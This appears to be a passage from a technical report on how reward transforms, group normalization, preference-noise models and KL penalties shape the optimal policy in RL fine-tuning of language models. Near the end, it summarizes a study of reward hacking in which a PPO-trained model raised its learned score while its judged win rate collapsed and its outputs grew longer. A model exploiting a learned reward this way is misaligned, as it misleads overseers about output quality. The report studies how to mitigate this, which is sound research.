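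As with pass@k, S depends on the optimal policy, and here it depends on that policy's whole reward distribution. Matrenok and colleagues reconstruct the distribution from the lowest reward upward, using a one-dimensional search for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding an offset that depends only on the prompt shifts F along with the rewards and leaves the policy unchanged. For quantile rewards without ties, they derive an explicit transform that depends only on k and β and applies to every prompt.

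Ordinary training on single outputs with the transformed reward has the same optimum as training on groups of k. Matrenok and colleagues tested this by training two models, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on the MATH problem set. They then evaluated both on AIME 2026, a harder competition released after both models. For each model, they estimated the reference success rates by drawing 30 reference outputs for each of 7,500 training problems, or 225,000 in total. This took about half an hour and added at most 5 percent to a training run of 10 to 12 hours.

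They trained with k = 1, 2 and 4. k = 1 usually gave the largest gain on a single attempt, but the larger values did better when the evaluation allowed more attempts. On the hardest MATH problems, their method performed about as well as a dedicated pass@k algorithm, while generating one new output per prompt at each step instead of k. In a second experiment, Qwen3 wrote programs, and the reward was the fraction of tests passed. The pattern was the same on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

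The formulas for the optimum may explain only part of these results. For the main method on mathematics, Matrenok and colleagues tried values of β between 0.00025 and 0.001. At β = 0.0005, the pass@4 optimum succeeds 91.7 percent of the time on prompts where the reference succeeds 10 percent of the time, and 94.4 percent of the time where the reference succeeds 80 percent of the time. The k = 1 optimum almost always succeeds on both. At such a small β, optimal success rates differ much less between easy and hard prompts than they do in the table, so the path of training probably also mattered.

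Estimation errors are largest on the hardest prompts. If the reference succeeds 1 percent of the time, there is a 74 percent chance that none of 30 samples is correct. For k = 4 and β = 0.1, the estimate of p* is 0 if no samples are correct and 0.553 if one is.

### GRPO's group normalization

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Positive affine transforms do not change the advantages, even if the transform differs between prompts, but curved transforms do. For a group of three outputs, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Squaring these rewards to 0, 1 and 4 gives advantages of −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training now discourages the middle output.

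Normalization can also cancel a transform that an engineer wants. The pass@k multiplier is the same for every output for a given prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying the multiplier after normalization.

The rule about curvature does not apply to groups of two. Their advantages are always 1 and −1, or zero for a tie, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. In larger groups, the relative sizes of the reward differences also matter, and as the group grows, the advantage approaches (r − mean)/σ, where the mean and standard deviation σ are those of the reward under the current policy.

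Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, characterize the policies at which GRPO with its standard penalty stops changing. They ignore clipping, which limits the size of each update. Let A(y) be the expected advantage of output y in a group whose other members come from the same policy, and Ā the average of A under that policy. A stationary policy satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β).

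This has the form of the forward KL optimum, with advantages in place of rewards. (Vojnovic and Yun call this divergence the reverse KL, the opposite of the naming used here.) It differs from the tilted policy because 1/(1 − z) replaces the exponential and the advantages depend on the policy. In large groups, dividing by σ has the same effect as replacing β with β·σ. For example, the forward KL policy (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) has a reward standard deviation of 0.84, so it is stationary for large-group GRPO at β = 1/0.84, or about 1.19. As a policy concentrates on outputs with similar rewards, σ falls and the effective penalty weakens.

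Vojnovic and Yun can solve the equation exactly when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the reference gives the better answer a probability of 0.1, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The better answer's probability is then 0.451 under the tilted policy, 0.585 under GRPO with groups of two, and 0.838 with very large groups. As long as the reference gives the better answer a nonzero probability, that answer's stationary probability is at least 1 − β for groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) for large groups. At β = 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote, these bounds are 0.96 and 0.998. The reference then has almost no influence on the stationary policy, although a training run may never sample the better answer if it is rare enough under the reference.

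Two changes to the algorithm together restore the tilted policy. The first corrects the penalty so that its gradient is that of the reverse KL, which brings back the exponential. The second subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With G outputs per group, this multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G, which acts as a small increase in β. With only the first change, the advantages still depend on the policy, and there can be more than one stationary policy when groups are large.

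### Functions of the success probability

Many training runs for reasoning models omit the KL penalty, so the formulas for regularized optima do not apply to them. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, with correct/incorrect rewards, several training methods each maximize the average over prompts of h(p(x)), where p(x) is the success probability on prompt x and h is an increasing function that depends on the method.

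The gradient of h(p) is h′(p)·∇p, so one can find h by working out how a method scales ∇p:

1. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each output's log-probability gradient by its reward. The average is ∇p, so h(p) = p.
2. Rejection sampling keeps drawing until it has a set number of correct outputs, then averages their log-probability gradients. This average is ∇p/p, the gradient of log p, so h(p) = log p.
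3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. The average is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), so h(p) = 2·arcsin(√p).

Finite groups give a different h. Suppose a method draws M outputs. For any one of them, let s be the number of correct outputs among the other M − 1. Let b_s be the weight the method gives that output if it is correct, and a_s the weight if it is wrong. Davis and Recht prove that h′(p) is the expected value of b_s − a_s. An engineer can also use this result to choose weights that approximate any smooth h.

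For GRPO with groups of two, b_s − a_s is 1 for both values of s, so h(p) = p rather than an arcsine. With groups of eight, h′(p) never exceeds √7, about 2.65, whereas the arcsine's slope is about 10 at p = 0.01. At common group sizes, the arcsine therefore greatly overstates how much GRPO emphasizes very hard prompts.

All these functions act on a prompt's success probability and treat all its correct outputs the same. By contrast, a monotone transform applied directly to the 0 and 1 rewards multiplies the difference between them by the same factor on every prompt, so it cannot favor hard prompts over easy ones.

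### When the choice of function matters

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to the identity. For a single prompt, every increasing h ranks policies in the same order. With many prompts and a policy flexible enough to set each success probability independently, every increasing h has the same optimum, a success probability of 1 on every prompt. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard classification losses, which lead to the same decision boundary when a line can separate the classes perfectly. They acknowledge that h may affect the course of training and that its effects are hard to predict with several prompts.

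The argument fails if the network lacks the capacity to maximize the success rate on every prompt at once. Suppose shared parameters limit the model to success rates of either 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts or 0.45 on both. Under the identity, the first outcome scores higher, with an average of 0.5 against 0.45. Under the logarithm, the second scores higher, because 0.45 × 0.45 is larger than 0.9 × 0.1. The second also scores higher under pass@4, which is another increasing function of p, while the first scores higher under the arcsine. All four functions increase with the success rate on each prompt, but maximizing their averages can select different models.

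A KL penalty makes h matter even if the policy can treat each prompt separately. The pass@k argument applies to any smooth h, so wherever the best success probability p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

log(p*/(1 − p*)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) = h′(p*)/β.

The next table gives the slopes of four functions and their optima at β = 0.5 for prompts with reference success rates of 0.1 and 0.8.

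| h(p) | Slope at p = 0.1 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.9 | Optimum from 0.1 | Optimum from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.451 | 0.967 |
| 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 2.92 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.395 | 0.809 |
| log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.679 | 0.969 |
| 2·arcsin(√p) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 | 1 | 1 |

Retuning β does not remove these differences. With h(p) = p, lowering β to 0.34 raises the hard prompt's optimum to 0.679, matching the logarithm, but it also raises the easy prompt's optimum to 0.987, above the logarithm's 0.969.

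The last row shows that the optimal policy can stop giving wrong answers entirely despite a KL penalty. The earlier argument against deterministic optima assumed that moving a small probability ε to a worse output reduces reward in proportion to ε. The arcsine is infinitely steep at p = 1, so the same move reduces the arcsine term by about 2√ε, which outweighs the reduction in the KL penalty. This result assumes infinitely large groups and the reverse KL. Finite groups limit the slope, which brings the optimum back below 1, and under GRPO's usual penalty the stationary success rate also stays below 1.

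### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do give a reason to prefer the logarithm. Supervised learning usually maximizes the log-probability of the correct answer, and they argue that reinforcement learning with a correctness checker should do the same. The average reward, on this view, is only a first approximation to that goal. The approximation comes from the series

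log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, so the gradient of log p is the sum over k ≥ 1 of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. Ordinary training keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

Their method, MaxRL, draws N outputs and averages the log-probability gradients of the correct ones, skipping prompts that have none. At least one output is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and in that case the expected average is ∇p/p. The expected update is therefore

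((1 − (1 − p)^N)/p)·∇p,

which is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. REINFORCE divides the same sum by N instead of by the number of correct outputs. Drawing more outputs makes REINFORCE less noisy, whereas for MaxRL it also changes the objective. With N = 16, the weight on a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 is about 15, compared with 100 for the true logarithm and 1 for REINFORCE. The version used in practice also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which shortens the series by one term.

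The clearest test was image classification on ImageNet, where the researchers could also maximize the log-probability directly. Starting from low success rates, REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to direct maximization once it had enough samples. A perfect classifier would be optimal under every increasing h, so this shows that h can determine whether training gets close to that optimum.

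In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL did better with 4 outputs per maze than RLOO, a REINFORCE variant, did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. On GSM8K, a small set of school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model was trained for up to 50 passes over the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt scores after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and lost much less of its pass@k.

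Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, drawing 16 outputs per problem. MaxRL's single-attempt scores were similar to or better than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the original model in 7 of the 8 model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

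These experiments support giving hard prompts more weight, but they do not show that the logarithm is the best way to do so. Pass@k training, which also favors hard prompts, also improved results over many attempts, though it often reduced single-attempt success somewhat. With 16 outputs per problem, MaxRL optimizes a truncated series whose slope is far below the logarithm's on the hardest prompts. GRPO also differs from MaxRL on easy prompts, where its weight rises again as p approaches 1 if groups are large. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to sharpening when a dataset contains many easy problems, but they leave a detailed test to future work.

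## Finding out whether comparison data supplies the reward gaps

The calculations so far took the reward as given. A learned reward usually comes from comparisons, in which an annotator reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A single comparison only ranks the two outputs. A large set of comparisons may also supply the reward gaps that a tilted policy needs, depending on how annotators make mistakes and how much they disagree with one another.

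### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a kind of data is good enough for a given use. It assumes unlimited data and sorts all possible rewards into groups, once for the data and once for the use:

1. Two rewards belong to the same data group if they would produce exactly the same data. A learning method can end at any reward in the true reward's group, so these groups describe the ambiguity of the data.
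2. Two rewards belong to the same use group if they lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policy. Replacing the true reward with another from its use group does no harm, so these groups describe how much ambiguity the use tolerates.
3. The data is sufficient if every data group lies inside a single use group.

For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produce the same error-free comparisons as rewards of 0, 1 and 4. The two sets give the same best-of-n policy but different tilted policies. Error-free comparisons are therefore enough to determine the best-of-n policy, but not the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

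The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover agents that earn rewards over many steps. With an entropy bonus of fixed weight, the optimal policy tolerates the potential shaping and the shifts of reward between next states described earlier, but not a change of scale. Several kinds of data about complete paths can be checked against this:

- Noisy comparisons whose error rate follows a known logistic curve determine the reward up to potential shaping, apart from steps the agent can never reach. They are sufficient.
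- Choices between lotteries over paths also leave a positive scale factor open, so they are sufficient only if the engineer can retune the weight of the entropy bonus.
- Error-free comparisons leave at least as much open as lotteries do. The paper does not work out exactly how much more.

If annotators also compare parts of paths, comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward of every possible step exactly, because annotators can compare a single step with an empty path worth zero. Error-free comparisons leave only the scale of the rewards open in some environments, but in others they leave open every monotone transform that keeps zero at zero. They can reveal ratios between rewards because a path's value is the sum of its step rewards. Ignoring discounting, an annotator who prefers two steps of one kind to one step of another shows that the second reward is less than twice the first,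 and enough such comparisons can determine the ratio.

There are no such sums when a model writes one answer and gets one score. For that case, the next table uses the earlier list of harmless reward changes to show the most demanding problem that can be solved with each kind of data. All comparisons are between outputs for the same prompt.

| Data | Rewards that fit equally well | Sufficient for |
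|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons | Any increasing function of r, possibly different for each prompt | Best-of-n and other rules that use only order |
| Choices between lotteries | a(x)·r + b(x) | A separate KL budget for each prompt |
| Logistic noise of unknown scale | a·r + b(x), one a for all prompts | A shared KL budget, or a KL penalty with β retuned |
| Logistic noise of known scale | r + b(x) | A KL penalty with β fixed |

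Engineers usually measure reward in units of the noise, so that a gap of 1 always means a preference rate of 0.73. The unknown factor a then becomes part of the choice of β. The offset b(x) remains undetermined in every row, but comparisons between outputs for different prompts could fix it up to one shared constant. That would help anyone who plans to apply a curved transform, because the transformed reward gaps depend on the offsets.

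### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

Under logistic noise, an annotator who makes mistakes provides more information about the reward gaps than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap. If the rewards of three outputs are 0, 1 and 2, annotators prefer the third output to the second 73 percent of the time. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, they prefer it 95 percent of the time. A perfect annotator prefers the third output every time in both cases.

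Annotator noise reveals reward gaps only if the error rate varies with the size of the gap. If an annotator presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time on every pair, the higher-reward output wins 90 percent of comparisons whether the gap is large or small. Unlimited data from this annotator would reveal only the order of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues accordingly warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

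Measuring a gap also takes far more data than learning which output is better. With 100 comparisons of one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.33 when the true preference rate is 0.9, and about 1.0 when it is 0.99. At β = 0.1, an error of 1.0 in the gap changes the optimal odds by a factor of about 22,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 at a rate of 0.99 would take about 10,000 comparisons of that pair.

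Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators of real datasets typically compare a given pair only once, so the reward model has to pool information from similar outputs. They prove that a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can recover the true reward gaps this way, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward. The error bound grows as preference rates approach 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing outputs with fairly similar rewards.

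### How the noise model sets the gaps

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from a picture of how people choose. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each output and picks the output with the higher total. The annotator's choice is not random, but the selection of the annotator is. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the preference rate is

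p = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), so gap = log(p/(1 − p)).

If the difference follows a standard Gaussian distribution instead, then p = Φ(gap), where Φ is that distribution's cumulative distribution function. This is the Thurstone model, from 1927. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the logistic form corresponds to a Gumbel-distributed bias for each output. Preference rates for isolated pairs give no evidence for one distribution over the other.

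Suppose annotators prefer output A to a baseline output 90 percent of the time, and output B to the same baseline 99 percent of the time. With the baseline's reward set to 0, the logistic model gives A and B rewards of 2.20 and 4.60, and the Gaussian model gives them 1.28 and 2.33. Both models fit the two rates exactly. But the gap between B and A is slightly larger than the gap between A and the baseline under the logistic model (2.40 against 2.20) and smaller under the Gaussian model (1.04 against 1.28), so rescaling can't make the two sets of rewards match.

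The next table shows the tilted policies when the reference probabilities of the baseline, A and B are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Noise model | β | Baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.750 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian | 0.467 | 0.030 | 0.235 | 0.734 |

The policies in the top and bottom rows have the same KL divergence from the reference, about 1.32. Most of the difference at β = 1 therefore came from regularization strength, but the objectives still differ. For example, the baseline output is a third less likely under the rescaled Gaussian model.

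The choice of noise model matters more as win rates become more extreme, and an optimizer pushes the policy toward the high extreme. An output that beats the baseline 99.99 percent of the time has a logistic reward of 9.21, so its lead over B is about as large as B's lead over the baseline. Under the Gaussian model, its reward is 3.72, and its lead over B is 60 percent as large as B's lead over the baseline.

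An engineer can check the noise model by having annotators compare A and B directly. The logistic model predicts that B wins 91.7 percent of the time and the Gaussian model predicts 85.2 percent, so a few hundred comparisons would usually tell them apart. The check works because gaps must add up across a chain of outputs. By Kallus's additivity argument, if the gaps are dense enough, only one noise curve at most can fit all the rates, apart from its scale. The check requires repeated comparisons of the same outputs, which ordinary preference datasets lack, and it may show that neither model fits.

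### When annotators always agree

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model maximizes the log-probability of the recorded choices. If annotators always prefer the same output in a pair, this log-probability keeps rising as the reward gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The factor exp(−gap/β) in the losing output's optimal odds then goes to zero at every β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL term constrains the policy less and less as preferences approach certainty.

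Small samples cause the same problem when the true preferences are mixed. If annotators prefer one output 80 percent of the time, there is a 33 percent chance that they choose it in all five of five comparisons. With one comparison per pair, the observed rate is always 0 or 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is especially vulnerable to infinite reward gaps. It skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using β·log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the policy can be any distribution, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with the best-fitting reward, so infinite gaps in that reward carry over to the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is more robust in practice because engineers regularize the reward model, which keeps its gaps finite.

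The sizes of the gaps then come from the regularization rather than the annotators. Suppose a reward model is fitted to one comparison with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap. The fitted gap is 1.63 at λ = 0.1 and 3.36 at λ = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds between the two responses differ by a factor of more than 30 million across these two fits, although the data is the same.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a more general objective that replaces the reward with a function of preference rates. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the rate at which annotators prefer y to y′, and let μ be the distribution from which the comparison outputs y′ come. For a non-decreasing function Ψ, the objective is

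E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π and y′ from μ. The optimum is a tilted policy whose reward for y is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over μ. If Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which is ordinary RLHF.

This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a preference rate from 0.9 to 0.99 increases Ψ slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The paper's remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) = p, so the same two changes increase it by 0.09 and 0.4. The reward is then an output's average win rate against μ, so it lies between 0 and 1 and every gap is finite.

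If annotators always prefer one of two outputs, and μ and the reference each give both outputs probability one half, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, counting an output's comparison with itself as half a win. The optimal policy returns the preferred output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO returns it with probability 1 at every β.

IPO can also learn from the comparisons directly. For each pair, it trains the policy's log-odds of the preferred output over the other to exceed the reference policy's by 1/(2β), with a squared penalty for deviating from this target. In a small experiment with three outputs and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO converged to a deterministic policy at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. The paper did not test either method on language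 models.

IPO, however, replaces the missing gaps with ones that depend on μ rather than recovering them. If annotators never err and μ is the reference, an output's win rate is its quantile reward, with ties counted as half. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the effects of μ and π_ref on the optimal policy. Suppose three outputs, from worst to best, have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With error-free comparisons and β = 0.1, IPO returns the best output 71 percent of the time if μ equals the reference and 90 percent if μ is uniform. Changing which pairs annotators see therefore changes the objective, even though their preferences stay the same.

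Outputs that never appear in comparisons cause a further difficulty. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, annotators compare only two of three outputs. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between those two outputs' probabilities but does not constrain the third's, so infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

### When a correct order is enough

Reward gaps are hard to obtain, but Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need them. In their view, it need only be correct up to a monotone transform, because the purpose of the reward is to identify good outputs. They call this requirement order consistency, which means that whenever one output has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. The Bradley–Terry model is also meant to predict preference rates accurately.

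They therefore propose a simpler method, which splits each comparison into two examples, a winner and a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether an output is a winner. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. With enough data, this reward approaches the log-odds that an output beats a randomly chosen opponent, which is generally a nonlinear transform of the Bradley–Terry reward. For example, suppose opponents are drawn from a reference distribution that gives three outputs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the outputs' true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the learned rewards have gaps of 0.91 and 0.90, which is almost a pure change of scale. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 4, the gaps are 0.86 and 2.13, a ratio of about 1 to 2.5 instead of 1 to 3.

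The experiments comprised more than 12,000 runs with six language models, which were three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model played the part of the annotators, with added errors, and also supplied the true score for evaluation. The main findings were:

- The classifiers generally produced larger improvements in the true score than Bradley–Terry models did, at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.
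- The classifiers also held up better as the share of wrong labels rose toward 38 percent. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong.
- Comparing outputs for different prompts worked better than comparing outputs for the same prompt, especially when the outputs for each prompt were of similar quality.

Comparing across prompts may help less when the annotators are human. A reward model can score a recipe and an answer to a tax question on one scale, but a person may have no stable view about which is better.

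Sun and colleagues used best-of-500 to select outputs with each learned reward. They chose it over PPO partly because PPO would have required fine-tuning a language model for each of the 12,000 configurations. Best-of-n gives the same result under every increasing transform of the reward, so the experiments could not have detected any harm from distorted gaps. The results show that the classifiers ranked outputs well, and they support the argument for best-of-n and other rules that use only the order of a single reward.

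The argument fails for a KL penalty or a binding KL budget when there are three or more reward levels. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and a model learns 0, 1 and 4, it has the order right but leads to a different tilted policy, as in the earlier three-output example. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) makes the same distinction for training on many users' preferences: a correct order is enough at zero temperature, where the model's output is deterministic, but other temperatures require the users' average utility.

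Even when the order of the rewards determines the optimum, getting that order right may not be enough for training to reach it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the RLHF objective becomes nearly flat if the rewards of the policy's outputs vary too little, however accurate the reward model is. An increasing transform that squeezes the rewards together has this effect at a fixed β.

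Noisy labels also limit the theoretical guarantee for order consistency. Sun and colleagues' theorem applies only if the learned order agrees with more than 85 percent of the annotators' choices. If annotators mislabel 20 percent of pairs at random, even the true reward's order agrees with only 80 percent of new choices, so the theorem does not apply.

### What comparisons cost when users differ

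The Bradley–Terry model assumes one true reward, with disagreement between annotators as noise around it. If users want different things, a natural goal is to maximize their average utility, and comparisons may not contain enough information to do so. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and assume that the user prefers x to y with probability

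σ(κ·(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The number κ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. It is written as β in the paper, but in this report β is the KL weight. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users.

Suppose κ = 5 and about 2.5 percent of users value output a at 1 and every other output at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other output at 0.01. The few users with strong preferences almost always choose a, while the many with weak preferences choose the other output slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so overall, users choose each output in a pair half the time. Yet a has an average utility of 0.0247, about 2.5 times that of any other output. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify a as the best output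 from this data, and with many outputs a random guess will almost always miss it.

The cause is the curve of σ. A utility gap of 1 is 100 times as large as a gap of 0.01, but at κ = 5 it moves the preference rate only about 39 times as far from one half. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2)·(1 + exp(−κ))/(1 − exp(−κ)),

even with infinitely many users. This equals 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and 5.00 at κ = 10. Less reliable choices allow a better guarantee because σ is nearly straight over a small range, though they also require more data. The bound disappears if everyone has the same utilities, since the pooled comparisons then reveal them.

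One method achieves this bound exactly under any KL budget. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other policy within the budget beats more than half the time in comparisons. The proof needs little beyond the shape of σ:

1. The NLHF policy π wins at least half the time against π*, the policy within the budget that has the highest average utility.
2. For utilities between 0 and 1, straight lines bound the curve: the rate at which a user prefers x to y, minus one half, is at most κ·(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.
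3. Averaging over users and outputs gives L·U(π) ≥ ℓ·U(π*), where U is average utility. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound.

The result carries over to a KL penalty if the comparison is with policies that have no larger a divergence than the NLHF policy.

RLHF can do much worse, because it has to fit a single reward to preferences that no single reward describes. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three outputs in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with κ. At κ = 10, suppose one user in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other outputs at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Annotators see c about 100,000 times as often as a or b, so the fitted rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Output b beats c 0.0245 percent of the time and a beats c 0.0223 percent of the time, because the few users who value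 b almost always choose it over c. The fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although the average utility of a is 500 times as high.

This does no harm if the policy can return c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. The harm occurs when the reference splits its probability between a and b and almost never produces c. A KL budget of log 2 then lets the policy move nearly all its probability to either a or b, and RLHF moves it to b. For c to be negligible in this example, its reference probability would have to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, even though c dominates the comparison data.

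Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to this mismatch between the comparison data and the reference in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They analyze RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed maximum size. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. In a representative range of regularization strengths, the distortion grows in proportion to κ·B, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparison outputs come from the reference, it grows only in proportion to κ, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

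The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes a model trained on matched data as nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. This overstates the result if "best possible" means a model trained with full knowledge of users' utilities, because the lower bound of roughly κ/2 still applies. The practical lesson is to collect comparisons of outputs from the reference policy, or at least to check that the distribution of compared outputs is close to that of the reference policy. Old comparison data from a different model may fail this check.

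Information about users can recover some of the loss. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, where groups may overlap. The policy achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, still with one comparison per user. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite output and the KL budget allows the policy to return it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The researchers simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured utility directly from held-out ratings, which they could not have done with comparisons alone.

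## Choosing a transform for a stated goal

The equation that exposes a hidden transform also works in the other direction. If an engineer can state a target policy π_T, the reward

β·log(π_T(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

makes π_T optimal under the usual KL penalty. Asking only that better outputs become more likely does not settle the choice of transform, because every increasing transform has that effect. A goal settles it if it specifies a distribution over outputs or a quantity to average over them.

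### The highest average reward at a given KL

For this goal, the engineer should keep the raw reward r or apply a positive affine transform to it. No other reward gives a higher average of r at the same KL divergence, and the equal-KL test measures any reduction in that average from using a different reward.

The goal makes sense when an average of r means something, as it does for money saved or tests passed. The case is weaker for a reward learned with the Bradley–Terry model. That reward is measured in log-odds of preference, so raising an output's preference rate over a fixed rival from 0.99 to 0.996 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.73.

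The main danger is over-optimization of a learned reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on general instructions. Under the raw reward, the learned score kept rising while the trained model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by a separate model, fell. After one pass over the data, its length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1 percent, and its outputs were more than twice as long. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned score and improved the win rate.

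Fu and colleagues also tried two ways of rescaling the reward. Subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation gave a length-corrected win rate of 0.03 percent. Subtracting the lowest reward so far and dividing by the range gave 67 percent. At any moment in training, both are positive affine transforms, so neither changes the reward's shape. But dividing by the range shrinks the gaps between rewards much more than dividing by the standard deviation does, and shrinking the gaps has the same effect as raising β. The difference in win rates is therefore much more evidence about regularization strength than about the reward's shape.

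### Outputs that count as good

Another goal is to imitate the reference policy on the occasions when it does well. Wang and colleagues derived the matching transform in 2024:

1. Let G be the event that a person judges output y to be good. The target is the reference distribution conditioned on G, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·P(G|x,y).
2. At β = 1, the tilted policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(reward). The two agree if the reward is log P(G|x,y).
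3. Choose a benchmark output for each prompt, with reward r₀(x), and call y good if a person would prefer it to the benchmark. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(G|x,y) = σ(r(x,y) − r₀(x)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).
4. The reward to optimize is therefore log σ(r(x,y) − r₀(x)), the centered log-sigmoid.

At other values of β, the target is proportional to π_ref·P(G)^(1/β). When 1/β is a whole number m, P(G)^m is the probability that m independently chosen annotators all prefer y to the benchmark. Setting β = 0.1 therefore conditions π_ref on ten such annotators all preferring y.

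The transform log σ(r − r₀) has slope 1 − σ(r − r₀), which is close to 1 far below the benchmark r₀, one half at the benchmark and close to 0 far above it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two outputs that people prefer to the benchmark 99 percent and 99.9 percent of the time. The outputs' raw rewards are 4.60 and 6.91, so at β = 1 the raw optimum multiplies the odds of the better output by exp(2.31), or about 10. The transform reduces this factor to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 11 billion before the transform and 1.09 after it. The transform changes little for two poor outputs with preference rates of 1 and 10 percent, where the factor at β = 1 is 11 before and 10 after.

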